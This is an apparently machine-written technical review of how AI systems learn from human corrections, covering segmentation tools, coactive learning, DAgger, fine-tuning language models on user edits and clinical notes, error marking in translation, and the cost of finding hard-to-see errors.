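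Sporring then substitutes a learner that is wrongly confident about the second pixel.

| Pixel | Right label | Probability given to it | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first (already marked) | Background | 1 | 0 |
| A, second | Background | 1/8 | 3 |
| B, first | Background | 1/2 | 1 |
| B, second | Foreground | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | | | 5/4 |

Suppose the person can mark two pixels. Marking both pixels in image B supplies two unknown labels, or two bits of information, and lowers the average loss by 1/2, to 3/4. Marking both pixels in image A supplies only one bit, because the first label was already known, but it removes the three-bit error and lowers the average loss by 3/4, to 1/2.

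Marking image A is better for the labelling in the table, but not when averaged over all eight labellings that are still possible. The expected fall is then 0.50 bits for image B and about 0.40 bits for image A, which gives 0.25 bits of predictive information and removes about 0.15 bits of excess risk. If the learner had given the wrong label a probability of 15/16 instead of 7/8, marking image A would have been slightly better on average too.

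A system that requests labels where it is least certain would request one for image B, because nothing indicates that its confidence about image A is misplaced. People who choose what to correct can fix the confident mistake on image A, but only if they can see it.

### Regions nobody marked

When an annotator corrects a patch of lawn in a photograph and leaves the rest alone, Sporring advises against treating the rest as approved, even though doing so would give the learner thousands of extra labels without further annotation. The annotator may not have inspected every region she was shown, or accepted every region she inspected.

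The log can't show whether she inspected an unmarked region, let alone accepted it. If people mark only real errors, then

share of regions marked = share that are wrong × chance that a wrong region gets marked

Suppose annotators mark as wrong 5% of the regions they see. If they caught every error, the unmarked regions are all correct. But they may have caught only a quarter of the errors, which would mean that 20% of the regions were wrong and about 16% of the unmarked ones still are. The log would be the same in both cases. If annotators sometimes mark correct regions as well, the rate of those mistakes is also unknown.

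Sporring's remedy is an audit in which someone independently checks a random sample of the regions that the annotator saw and left unmarked. Researchers could then compare three ways of handling these regions in training: ignoring them, treating them as approved, and treating them as partial evidence of approval, weighted using the audit results.

Existing systems have to decide how to treat the pixels a user leaves unmarked. BIFSeg, by Wang and colleagues, retrains on the whole current mask and gives each pixel a weight. Pixels under a scribble get a high weight. Most unmarked pixels get a weight of 1, so retraining treats their current labels as correct. The weight drops to zero where the network gave foreground an intermediate probability, and also close to a scribble that contradicts the current label, since people scribble where the mask is wrong. This keeps doubtful labels out of retraining,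 but if the network assigns a wrong label with high confidence and the user doesn't notice, retraining reinforces the mistake.

Where a person chooses to click can also carry information. Sporring constructs a case in which a teacher marks one pixel if the first of two labellings is correct and a different pixel if the second is, although the labellings agree on both pixels. The learner can identify the correct labelling from the mark's position alone, but only by using the teacher's convention. Justifying such an inference from people's clicks would require a tested model of how they choose where to click.

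### Corrections that are better but not best

People often stop correcting before an output is perfect. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) analysed what a system can learn from such partial corrections in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. In each round, the system receives a request and returns an output, and the user responds with an improved output. For example, if a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, the system can infer that she would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. This order is probably not the best possible, but it is better than the one she got.

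Let U(x, y) be the value of an output to the user, which the system never observes, and let y*_t be the best output available. The user's feedback is α-informative if

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ α[U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)] − ξ_t

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user delivers. The slack ξ_t is zero or more and covers any shortfall. Suppose a translation has a value of 40 and the best one would be worth 100. If α is 0.1, an edit that raises the value to 46 satisfies the condition without slack. An edit that raises it only to 43 needs a slack of 3.

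The learning algorithm describes each output by a list of features and assumes that its value is a weighted sum of them. It returns the output that scores highest under its current weights. When the user responds, it adds the features of her version to the weights and subtracts those of its own. Shivaswamy and Joachims measure its performance by average regret, the average difference in value between the best output and the one the system returned. After T rounds,

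average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) Σ ξ_t + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where w* is the user's true set of weights and R is the greatest length a feature vector can have. If users satisfy the condition without slack, only the second term remains, and it halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

The proof shows that the total improvement users make over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so the average improvement shrinks towards zero. Because each improvement is at least a fixed share of the improvement that was possible, the system's outputs must be approaching the best ones.

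The guarantee weakens if the slack doesn't shrink to zero. With an average slack of 2 and an α of 0.1, the bound never falls below 20, however many corrections the system receives. The guarantee also depends on adequate features. Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users from real relevance ratings for web pages. No weighted sum of the features could reproduce those ratings exactly, and average regret levelled off above zero.

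The guarantee doesn't limit regret in rounds where the user can't see what is wrong. If she returns an output unchanged although a better one exists, the condition requires a slack of at least α times the difference in value. The bound divides slack by α, so it includes all of that round's regret. The weights also stay the same, because the algorithm adds and subtracts the same features. If she makes the output worse, the slack is larger still and the weights move in the wrong direction. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) explicitly assumes that, apart from mistakes, a user can always improve an output that isn't already the best.

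For web search the assumption seems reasonable. Shivaswamy and Joachims reused a study in which 16 undergraduates answered ten questions each with Google. Moving the results they clicked to the top improved the ranking for about 60% of queries, according to human assessors, and made it worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the order did not change. The clicks were still informative for students who unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order. Bad results are easier to improve on, though they may be harder to search through. It is less clear that a reviewer could improve a subtly flawed program as reliably, since each student only had to recognise a useful page.

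### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

There is another reason to train a system on corrections if it acts in steps. Engineers can train a car to drive by recording an expert and teaching the car to predict her steering from the view ahead. But an expert stays on the road, so the recordings contain no examples of what to do after drifting off it. Once the car makes a small mistake, it is in a situation that its training didn't cover, where it is likely to make another.

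Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let J be the expected total cost of a run of T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step. If a learner π departs from the expert π* with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil all the steps that follow. Errors do grow this fast on some tasks, so no tighter general bound exists.

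Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects labels where the learner goes wrong. It starts by training on the expert's own runs. Then the learner drives, and the expert records what she would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new learner on all of it and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the version that does best on validation runs. After enough rounds, one of the learners satisfies

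J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the average error of the best available policy over the situations that the learners reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with the length of the task. If u and the error rates stay the same, doubling the length of the task quadruples the extra cost allowed by the bound for plain imitation, but only doubles the part of DAgger's bound that grows with length.

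The gain depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. If the expert could steer back onto the road within a few steps, u is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. The two error rates also differ, because the expert may be harder to imitate on the verge than on the road. The bound assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss function, which deep networks don't generally have. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game, playing Super Mario Bros. and recognising handwriting, though the expert for Super Mario was a planning program rather than a person.

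DAgger avoids the problem of unmarked regions because the expert labels every situation, including those the learner handled correctly. This takes more work than correcting visible errors, and it assumes she knows the right action in situations she would never have got into herself. The argument about compounding errors barely applies to separate photographs, since a bad mask of the dog doesn't change the next picture. It applies better to video, where a model carries its mask from frame to frame, and to AI agents, whose early mistakes affect the rest of a run.

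### The same scribbles, used differently

Researchers can test whether the update matters by giving the same corrections to a system that retrains on them and one that doesn't. Sporring describes such a comparison for BIFSeg. Two clinical users scribbled on brain tumour outlines in MRI scans to mark errors. BIFSeg retrained part of its network on the scribbles. A conditional random field, a standard method, revised the labels without retraining, mostly by giving similar neighbouring pixels the same label. Both systems started from the same predictions and received the same single round of scribbles.

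The researchers scored the results by Dice, which is twice the shared area of two masks divided by the sum of their areas. BIFSeg reached 87.5% on tumour cores, against 85.9% for the alternative. The gain was larger on whole tumours, which the network had never trained on, with BIFSeg reaching 88.1% against 85.2%. Both differences were statistically significant.

The users gave the same information in both conditions, so the difference must come from what the systems did with it. But two users can't represent clinicians in general, and a Dice score doesn't measure any of the terms in Sporring's equation. The experiment also tests only output repair, because BIFSeg adapts to one scan at a time.

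An older experiment that Sporring describes suggests the same for models that people intend to reuse. In 2003, ten people used a tool called Crayons to train classifiers by painting examples and correcting mistakes. One algorithm updated quickly, and the other updated more slowly but generalised better. People took three to four minutes on average to finish a skin-detection task with the slower algorithm, and more than ten with the faster one. The difference was smaller on simpler tasks, and the study reported no statistical tests.

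### Learning from one image to the next

RootPainter provides a direct test of whether correcting a model's mistakes teaches it more than ordinary labelling. According to Sporring, two of the tool's developers annotated three sets of plant images in two ways, spending the same length of time on each. In corrective annotation they marked errors in the model's predictions, and in dense annotation they labelled images thoroughly. The researchers then compared measurements from each model's masks of new images with reference measurements. The models trained on corrections explained 80% of the variation in the reference measurements, and the densely trained ones explained 75%.

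The difference between corrective and dense annotation was not statistically significant. The experiment had only six combinations of person and dataset, so it could easily have missed a real advantage, and it doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Dense annotation was better for one annotator working on root nodules. Annotators always did corrective annotation first, so practice may have improved their dense annotation, or tiredness may have worsened it.

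A study of a three-dimensional version of RootPainter offers stronger evidence that learning can accumulate, although it had only one user. A physician outlined 933 hearts on CT scans while the model trained on her corrections. The last ten took her an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. The first assisted cases were slower than manual work, so the average saving across the whole project was smaller. Some of the speedup may also have come from her growing experience, which the study can't separate from the model's improvement. The timings exclude pauses of 20 seconds or more.

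The effect in Cellpose 2.0 appears larger, but part of it came from pretraining. One annotator corrected the model's masks of cells, and the model retrained before each new image. The annotator had to draw 167 objects by hand for one type of image and 158 for another, compared with 663 and 897 when everything was labelled before training. But the model that learned from corrections had already trained on other cell images. A version without this pretraining required 370 and 528 drawn objects, so pretraining accounts for roughly two-fifths of the reduction on the first type of image and half on the second.

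The comparison involved only one person and five training images of each type. It also counts drawn objects rather than minutes, so it leaves out the time spent inspecting the cells the model drew.

### Learning during a video

LIT-LoRA was designed to address SAM 2's failure to learn from repeated corrections. Yang and colleagues leave SAM 2's own parameters unchanged and add about 35,000 new ones, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). When the user corrects a frame, the system trains this add-on for about half a second. At the next error, the add-on produces a new mask, and if the user corrects that too, the system trains it again. The add-on starts afresh with each new video, so what it learns lasts beyond a single repair but doesn't carry over to other videos.

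In the main tests, a program simulated the user. Whenever a mask's IoU fell below 50%, the program clicked on the errors up to three times, and if that wasn't enough, it supplied the correct mask. LIT-LoRA reduced corrections by 18–34% across five test sets. The largest reduction was from 27.4 to 18.2 corrections per video, on a test set where objects often split apart.

These figures come mainly from videos that needed at least ten corrections. Most videos need few, so an ordinary collection would have fewer corrections to save. The 50% threshold is also lenient, since the mask that included the lawn with the dog would have passed easily. At a 75% threshold, the reduction was 17–24%.

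Learning from corrections can do harm. When Yang and colleagues retrained SAM 2's mask decoder on each correction, without a separate add-on, the number of corrections per video rose to 32.5, about 18% more than with no learning. They suggest that the decoder overfitted to individual errors and lost some of what it already did well. In the terms of Sporring's equation, the excess risk grew by more than the benefit of the corrections. Training the add-on on only the first correction resulted in 21.4 corrections per video, so training on the later ones also helped.

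Yang and colleagues also tested the system on six volunteers, who each annotated eight videos, including one for practice, with and without learning, in random order. Learning reduced the number of corrections by 42% but the time spent on them by only 23%. That time included pausing and locating the error as well as fixing it. The volunteers had seen the correct masks before they started, so they knew what to look for. The percentages are rough because only six people took part.

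LIT-LoRA treats a mask as accepted if the user doesn't correct it, and may store that mask in SAM 2's memory to guide later frames. This was safe in the simulations because the program detected every mask below the threshold. If a real annotator misses an error, it can enter the memory. SAM 2 estimates the quality of its own masks, and Yang and colleagues tried using these estimates to find errors automatically. In the dataset where objects split apart, the best setting correctly classified only 74% of masks as above or below 50% IoU. Replacing the user's judgement with the estimates made the system less effective, so a person still has to watch the video.

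## Edits to text as feedback for language models

People who use language models to draft emails, code or medical notes often edit the draft before using it. They make these edits for their own purposes, so developers can collect them without paying annotators. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single edit supplies three kinds of feedback that researchers usually study separately: a text to imitate, a preference for that text over the draft, and a measure of how much the user changed.

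Suppose a model drafts a hospital note with the dose "50 mg daily", and the clinician changes it to "5 mg daily" before signing. The edit corrects this note, but its effect on later notes depends on how the developer turns it into training data.

### Three training signals from one edit

Let x be the model's input, such as the patient's record, y the draft, and y′ the edited version. Given x, the model assigns a probability to each possible text, written π(y | x) for the draft.

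The simplest approach treats y′ as what the model should have written. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, then maximises the average log probability of the edited texts:

(1/n) Σ log π(y′_i | x_i)

The log probability of a note is a sum with one term for each word. If a clinician corrects only the dose in a 200-word note, one term is for the dose and the other 199 are for words the clinician left alone, which training treats as correct.

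The clinician evidently preferred y′ to y, so the two versions also form a preference pair. Misra and colleagues train on such pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO maximises

(1/n) Σ log σ(β log[π(y′_i | x_i) / π_ref(y′_i | x_i)] − β log[π(y_i | x_i) / π_ref(y_i | x_i)])

Here π_ref is the model before training, σ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, and β is a constant that the developer sets. Suppose the original model, on reaching the dose, writes "50" with probability 0.6 and "5" with probability 0.2. If training changes only these probabilities, to 0.3 and 0.4, the right note becomes twice as likely and the wrong one half as likely. With β at 1, σ rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

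For the cost, the developer measures the size of the edit, c = Δ(y, y′), and fits a function f that predicts it from x and y. Reinforcement learning then looks for a model that minimises

E[f(x, y) + β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

The second term penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The cost is a single number for the whole note, so it doesn't show which word was wrong or what should replace it.

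These signals also differ in what they do when the clinician misses the error and signs the note unchanged.

| Signal | She changes 50 to 5 | She overlooks the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text as target | The "5 mg" note becomes more likely | The "50 mg" note becomes more likely |
| Preference pair | "5 mg" gains on "50 mg" | No effect, because the two versions are identical |
| Edit size as cost | A small cost | No cost, as if the note were perfect |

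If someone editing a model's draft of a medical note fixes a typo but misses a wrong dose, the wrong dose appears in both the draft and the edited version. A preference pair made from the two versions then teaches the model about the typo but not the dose, while training the model to imitate the edited version still teaches it the wrong dose.

### Why the size of an edit misleads

The usual measure of edit size is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Changing "50 mg" to "5 mg" takes one edit, whether counted in characters or words. If a clinician also rewords a 40-word paragraph because she prefers a terser style, that might count as 40 word edits. Training a model to minimise this distance would then reward it 40 times as much for learning her style as for avoiding a tenfold overdose.

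Dividing by the length of the note doesn't help, because it changes both edit sizes in the same proportion. Misra and colleagues' theory works with other measures of edit size, and a developer could give doses more weight. But the developer would have to know in advance which words matter, and that depends on the patient and the drug.

The same edit can also have different reasons. A clinician might change "50 mg" to "5 mg" in a model's draft because the record lists 5 mg and the model misread it. Or the record might list 50 mg, but the patient has just told her that another doctor reduced the dose. Or the record might not specify a dose, and she prefers to start patients on less than her colleagues would. The log contains the same two strings in all three cases, but the model should learn different things from them. In the first case, it should learn to read records more carefully. In the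 second, it can learn nothing about reading the record, because the record didn't contain the new dose. In the third, it should adopt the lower starting dose, if at all, only when drafting for her.

### Inferring a user's taste

An earlier study, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), treated edits purely as evidence of users' preferences and left the model's parameters unchanged. After each edit, its method, CIPHER, prompts a language model to describe the preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points". For a new request, it retrieves the preferences inferred from the most similar earlier requests, combines them and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read and change this description.

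GPT-4 simulated both the user and the assistant. The simulated user had a hidden preference for each kind of document. Summaries of news articles, for example, had to suit young children. The simulated user first checked whether a draft met the preference and edited it only if it didn't. Gao and colleagues added this check because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft, including those that already met the preference.

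Over 200 rounds, the best of four CIPHER variants on each task reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, while the worst reduced it by about 22% and 59%. Summaries still needed five times as much editing as when the model received the hidden preference directly. A simpler method inferred a single preference for all documents from an initial set of edits. With this method, summaries needed about a third more editing than with no learning, even though every edit it learned from was sincere.

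CIPHER also treats any edit up to a set size as a sign that its current description of the user is right. If that size is even one token (a word or part of a word), it could count the change from 50 to 5 as approval.

In a small check, three people edited a mix of CIPHER's summaries and summaries written with knowledge of the preference. CIPHER's needed about twice as much editing, with a total edit distance of 211 against 98. The researchers had given the editors preferences to enforce, so the check measured how well CIPHER met those preferences, not whether it could infer a person's own.

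### When each signal works best

Misra and colleagues assume a developer has a log of drafts and edits from past use. The developer trains a model on the log and then deploys it. The model's score is the total size of the edits users make after deployment. These users may not be the people whose edits are in the log.

Their analysis rests on an assumption about how people edit. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user changes y to y′, and let π* be the best model. Then

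q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

The argument for using DPO on user edits assumes that the edits match the best model's probabilities. For example, if the best model is nine times as likely to write the "5 mg" note as the "50 mg" note, a clinician must be nine times as likely to change 50 to 5 as to change 5 to 50. Under this assumption, the probability that an edited text is preferred to its draft follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with expected edit costs in place of rewards. This justifies using DPO on these pairs, even though the model wrote only the draft.

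They also assume that, for any draft, the user has a probability of at least γ of producing the best possible response in one edit. It follows that edited texts are closer than the drafts to the best model's output. At most a fraction 1 − γ of the original distance remains, which is 10% if γ is 0.9 but 90% if γ is 0.1.

A model trained to imitate the edits inherits what remains. If D is the distance between the original model and the best one, the imitator's shortfall is at most

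ε + O((1 − γ)D)

More data reduces ε but not the second term, so imitation suits users who fix everything in a single edit. The bound for DPO does not contain γ, because a preference pair only requires the edit to be an improvement, much as in coactive learning. But DPO needs a log that covers the kinds of text on which the candidate models differ, and it needs more examples as that coverage gets worse. Learning from edit cost works best where the other two methods do badly, provided that the original model produces good responses often enough and the cost is a simple function of the text.

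Misra and colleagues define the best model as the one that minimises expected edit cost while staying close to the original. If clinicians routinely overlook a wrong dose, a note containing that error has no edit cost and counts as good under this definition. The theory's guarantees are therefore about how much users will edit, which reflects correctness only to the extent that users notice errors.

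Since no signal is best everywhere, Misra and colleagues propose two combinations. Early ensembling trains one model on the imitation and preference objectives together. Late ensembling trains several models separately and chooses among them during use, picking for each request the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α√(log t / N)

Here t is the number of requests so far and N is the number sent to that model. The subtracted term is larger for models with few trials, so the system keeps testing them before it settles on one.

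The experiments used the email and summary tasks from Gao and colleagues, with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and Qwen 3 32B as the user. A strong user edited each draft to satisfy the whole hidden preference, while a weak user edited it to satisfy only a random part. The models trained on 20,000 summary edits or 10,000 email edits, then handled 200 requests from a strong user. The table gives the average edit distance per request, divided by response length, so lower is better.

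| Method | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, imitation helped a great deal when the model trained on a strong user's edits and hardly at all when it trained on a weak user's, as the theory predicts. On emails, the difference between the two was small. DPO did best on emails, but training it on a strong user's edits made summaries worse than no training. Models trained with DPO also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers trimmed repetition from all outputs before scoring.

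Misra and colleagues favour the late ensemble because it never trailed the best method by much. Its largest shortfall averaged 0.159, but the early ensemble's was 0.161, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The early ensemble also had the lower cost in three of the four settings. The evidence for combining signals is good on summaries, where both ensembles beat every individual method by a wide margin, and weak on emails.

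The experiments left out learning from cost because the version in the theory is too hard to compute. All the editors were simulated users, who enforced style and format preferences that they could check by reading the response. A strong simulated user of this kind doesn't overlook an error such as a wrong dose, and it has no information about the facts that the assistant couldn't have had.

### Edits that contain new information

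Clinicians often do know such facts. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied edits to notes that a tool had drafted from recorded consultations. Their data covered 30,000 anonymised encounters in more than 50 specialties in the United States between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to split each revision of the clinician's assessment and plan into atomic edits, each the smallest change made for a single reason.

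One way to classify edits to clinical text is by whether they change clinical content, whether the material given to the model supports them, and whether they reflect general standards or personal habit. An edit is grounded if the material supports it and ungrounded otherwise. An ungrounded edit may be accurate, but training the model to reproduce it teaches the model to write details it has no evidence for.

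Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of the notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. An automatic tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed 20 and judged 80% to be true positives. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%. With a sample of 20, the true figure could plausibly be between about a third and a little over half. The estimate also omits ungrounded edits that the tagger missed. Even the low end would be a serious problem for a developer who planned to train on every edit.

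The real notes are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small language models drafted summaries of hospital stays from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match a clinician's summary of the same stay, first in content and then in style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found them all reasonable.

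Fine-tuning on the edited summaries made the models' summaries resemble the clinicians' more closely but also made them less accurate.

| Model | Match with clinicians' medical terms (0–1) | Accuracy against the record (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

A developer looking only at the middle column would conclude that training had worked. Jeong and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to tag each atomic edit, undid the ungrounded ones and trained the models again. The match with clinicians' summaries still generally improved, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. They judged the original model better grounded than the one trained on raw edits in eight cases, and the model trained on filtered edits at least as well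 grounded as the original in nine.

Also undoing personal edits gave mixed results, perhaps because the tagger could hardly recognise them. It agreed with clinicians on whether an edit was personal in only 13 of 25 cases, and the clinicians were unanimous in only 16. It agreed with them on whether an edit was grounded 78% of the time for Gemma's summaries.

The simulated edits were also very large. On average, they made Llama's summaries half again as long and nearly tripled the length of Qwen's, mostly because the clinicians' versions contained much more detail. A busy clinician would probably add less, so raw edits may do less harm in practice than in this experiment. The main results largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering instead of GPT-5.5.

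Filtering out an edit can reintroduce an error, because it restores the draft's wording. Suppose the record contains no dose, the model invented 50 mg, and the clinician knew from the patient that the dose was 5 mg. If the tagger labels her correction ungrounded, the invented dose goes back into the training text. A better target would omit the dose or flag it as missing, but neither the draft nor the edited version does that.

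### Marking errors instead of rewriting them

The clinician could also have clicked on "50" to mark it as wrong without typing a replacement. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared marking errors with correcting them, using machine translations of TED talks from English into German. Ten students, eight of them training as translators or interpreters, marked the wrong words in some sentences and rewrote others.

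Rewriting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors. Kreutzer and colleagues estimate the extra time at 42 seconds per sentence, after adjusting for differences between people, talks and sentence lengths. Everyone did the rewriting first, so practice may have made the marking faster. Their measurements don't support their conclusion that marking reduces effort by "several orders of magnitude", since the largest ratio is about 20, for clicks and keystrokes per character.

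To train on marks, Kreutzer and colleagues weight each word of the model's own translation:

Σ δ_t log π(ŷ_t | x, ŷ_<t)

Here ŷ_t is the word at position t and ŷ_<t is everything before it. In the version that worked best, δ is 0.5 for an unmarked word and −0.5 for a marked one. Marking "50" makes the model less likely to write "50" but doesn't teach it to write "5" instead. As with edits, training treats whatever the person left alone as correct.

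| | Marking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences left unchanged | 26.2% | 0.3% |
| Agreement between annotators (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| BLEU after training (23.9 before) | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| New translations judged better than the old | 43.0% | 49.1% |
| New translations judged worse | 36.4% | 34.7% |

BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. Training on about 1,000 marked sentences raised the model's BLEU score as much as training on about 1,000 rewritten ones. When the researchers kept only a fifth of the rewritten sentences, to match the labour of marking, the model scored 24.1 BLEU. The three people who compared translations slightly preferred the model trained on rewritten sentences, but they judged only 120 sentences for each model.

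It is less clear that the position of the marks helped. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the marks with a single weight per sentence, based on the share of words marked, BLEU was 24.5. Marks placed at random gave 24.1. The model may have learned mainly which sentences were poor.

The students changed about twice as many words when rewriting translations as they marked when marking errors, partly because they could not mark a missing word or a problem with word order. But when rewriting, they also overcorrected, changing translations that were already adequate. They missed real errors too. The model had turned the program name "cadnano" into "Caboano", and the wrong name remained in the rewritten sentence. Kreutzer and colleagues found that students tended to miss errors of meaning in fluent text when something more obvious in the sentence needed fixing.

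Marks can also guide a model in correcting the marked output. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) had professional translators click on the wrong words in translations of software documentation, then prompted a language model to fix them, showing it five similar examples. Llama 13B changed 7% of the marked words when it had to find the errors itself and 15% when the prompt included the marks. Among the 100 sentences with the most such changes, the share that it repaired correctly rose from 32% to 67%.

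The translators' marks barely changed the share of wrong words that GPT-3.5 edited, which was 77% without them and 78% with them. The marks reduced its changes to unmarked words from 16% to 14%. GPT-3.5 was correcting translations by Llama 13B, not its own. A capable model may need only a clinician's click on a wrong dose of "50" to find the right one in the patient's record, but she has to type the dose if she learned it from the patient.

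## How hard an error is to see, and what finding it costs

A clinician who clicks on a wrong dose has already noticed it. Her chance of noticing it depended on the error's visibility, meaning how well a person can perceive the output, the standard it should meet, and the gap between them. Visibility affects how many errors people find and how long they spend on each.

### Three conditions for seeing an error

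To see an error, a person has to perceive the output, know the standard it should meet, and find where it falls short, and they can fail at any one of these while managing the other two.

A hole three pixels wide in the dog's mask may not show up when a large photograph is shrunk to fit a screen. The annotator knows what the dog looks like and would spot the hole if she zoomed in, so she only needs a display that shows it clearly. When professional annotators rated masks for *Segment Anything* (2023), which introduced the first of Meta's models, they had five views of each mask, designed to expose different types of error.

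Someone who hasn't read a book can read every word of its summary and still miss an error. Suppose the summary says the butler inherits the house, but in the book the niece does. The reader can't detect this mistake from the summary alone because she has nothing to compare it with. With the book open at the right chapter, she would find the error in a minute.

A mathematician checking an eighty-page proof has the whole output and knows the standard, which is that every line must follow from earlier ones. The flaw may be a single line that divides by a quantity that could be zero. He may read past it on his own but would recognise it if somebody pointed to it, which is why researchers have built AI critics that locate errors.

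More time might help the mathematician, but it won't help the reader who doesn't have the book. The novices who disagreed about whether a bottle's handle was part of the bottle could see the handle perfectly well, so they needed a rule rather than more time.

### A simple cost model

Suppose reviewers check n outputs, and a share p of them are faulty. Inspecting an output takes t seconds, and a reviewer catches a fault with probability d. Repairing a fault takes r seconds, and missing one does harm worth h seconds of work. The expected cost is

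nt + npdr + np(1 − d)h

The three terms are inspection, repair and harm. Reviewers pay for inspection on every output, including those with nothing wrong. Dividing the inspection time, nt, by the number of faults found, npd, gives the inspection time per fault found:

t / (pd)

Suppose two batches each contain 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. The faults in one batch are easy to see, like a patch of lawn in a mask, while those in the other are hard to see, like bugs in a long program.

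| | Easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection time per output | 4 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Chance of catching a fault | 95% | 50% |
| Total inspection time | 4,000 seconds | 600,000 seconds |
| Faults found | 95 | 50 |
| Inspection time per fault found | 42 seconds | 12,000 seconds |
| Faults missed | 5 | 50 |

Finding a fault takes about 285 times as long in the second batch, because inspection takes 150 times as long and the lower detection rate nearly doubles the time per fault found. After 167 hours of work, half the faults in the second batch remain.

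Without any inspection, the cost would be nph. Inspecting everything is therefore worthwhile only if

h > r + t / (pd)

In the second batch, checking is worthwhile only if a missed fault would waste more time than the 12,000 seconds needed to find it plus the time needed to repair it. A security hole in a payment system would easily do that much damage, but a clumsy sentence in an email wouldn't.

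Finding each fault takes longer as the AI system improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are faulty, inspection takes about 7 minutes per fault found in the easy batch and 33 hours in the hard one. The remaining faults may also be harder to see, which would add to the time.

### Visible and hidden parts of objects

Testing the effect of visibility requires changing what people can see while keeping the task the same, and few studies do this. *OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) describes an animation tool that pauses to let users inspect and repair an AI system's intermediate decisions. Its eight users finished a median of 71.4% faster with AI help than by hand. Because the comparison was with manual work, it doesn't show how much the users gained from being able to see the decisions.

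Partly hidden objects provide a closer test. In *Semantic Amodal Segmentation*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2015) had five to seven people outline the objects in each of 500 photographs, including their hidden parts. Median agreement between annotators was 0.723 for the full shapes and 0.756 for the visible parts alone, where 1 is perfect agreement.

That difference is small, but the measure could hardly have detected a large one, because it counts two outlines as a match if their IoU is at least 0.5. On average, 21% of an object was hidden. If two annotators agree about everything visible in such an object but put the hidden part in completely different places, their outlines share 79 units of area out of a combined 121, which gives an IoU of 0.65 and still counts as a match.

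In Zhu and colleagues' study, checkers sent back obvious mistakes, such as a missing object or one marked as behind another when it was in front. They left the exact position of hidden edges to the annotator's discretion, because they couldn't see those edges either and had no clear criterion for judging where the line should go.

In *EgoMaize*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case of maize photographed from inside the rows, where neighbouring plants' stems and leaves cross. Four annotators outlined the plants in ten difficult images under two sets of rules. The mean IoU between pairs of annotators was 0.59 when they had to draw all the hidden parts, and 0.82 when they could fill in a hidden gap only if the visible parts around it showed how the plant continued.

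The cautious rules raised agreement partly by leaving annotators less to guess. They also required annotators to set aside maize they couldn't confidently assign to a plant. That maize covered an average of 23% of each image across the dataset.

Annotators can agree and still be wrong, so Li and colleagues also photographed ten plants, first with their stems exposed and then with them covered. Outlines of the covered plants had an IoU of 0.80 with the exposed reference when annotators followed the cautious rules and 0.69 when they completed everything. The researchers present this as a small validation, not proof, but it suggests that some of what annotators drew behind the leaves was wrong as well as inconsistent.

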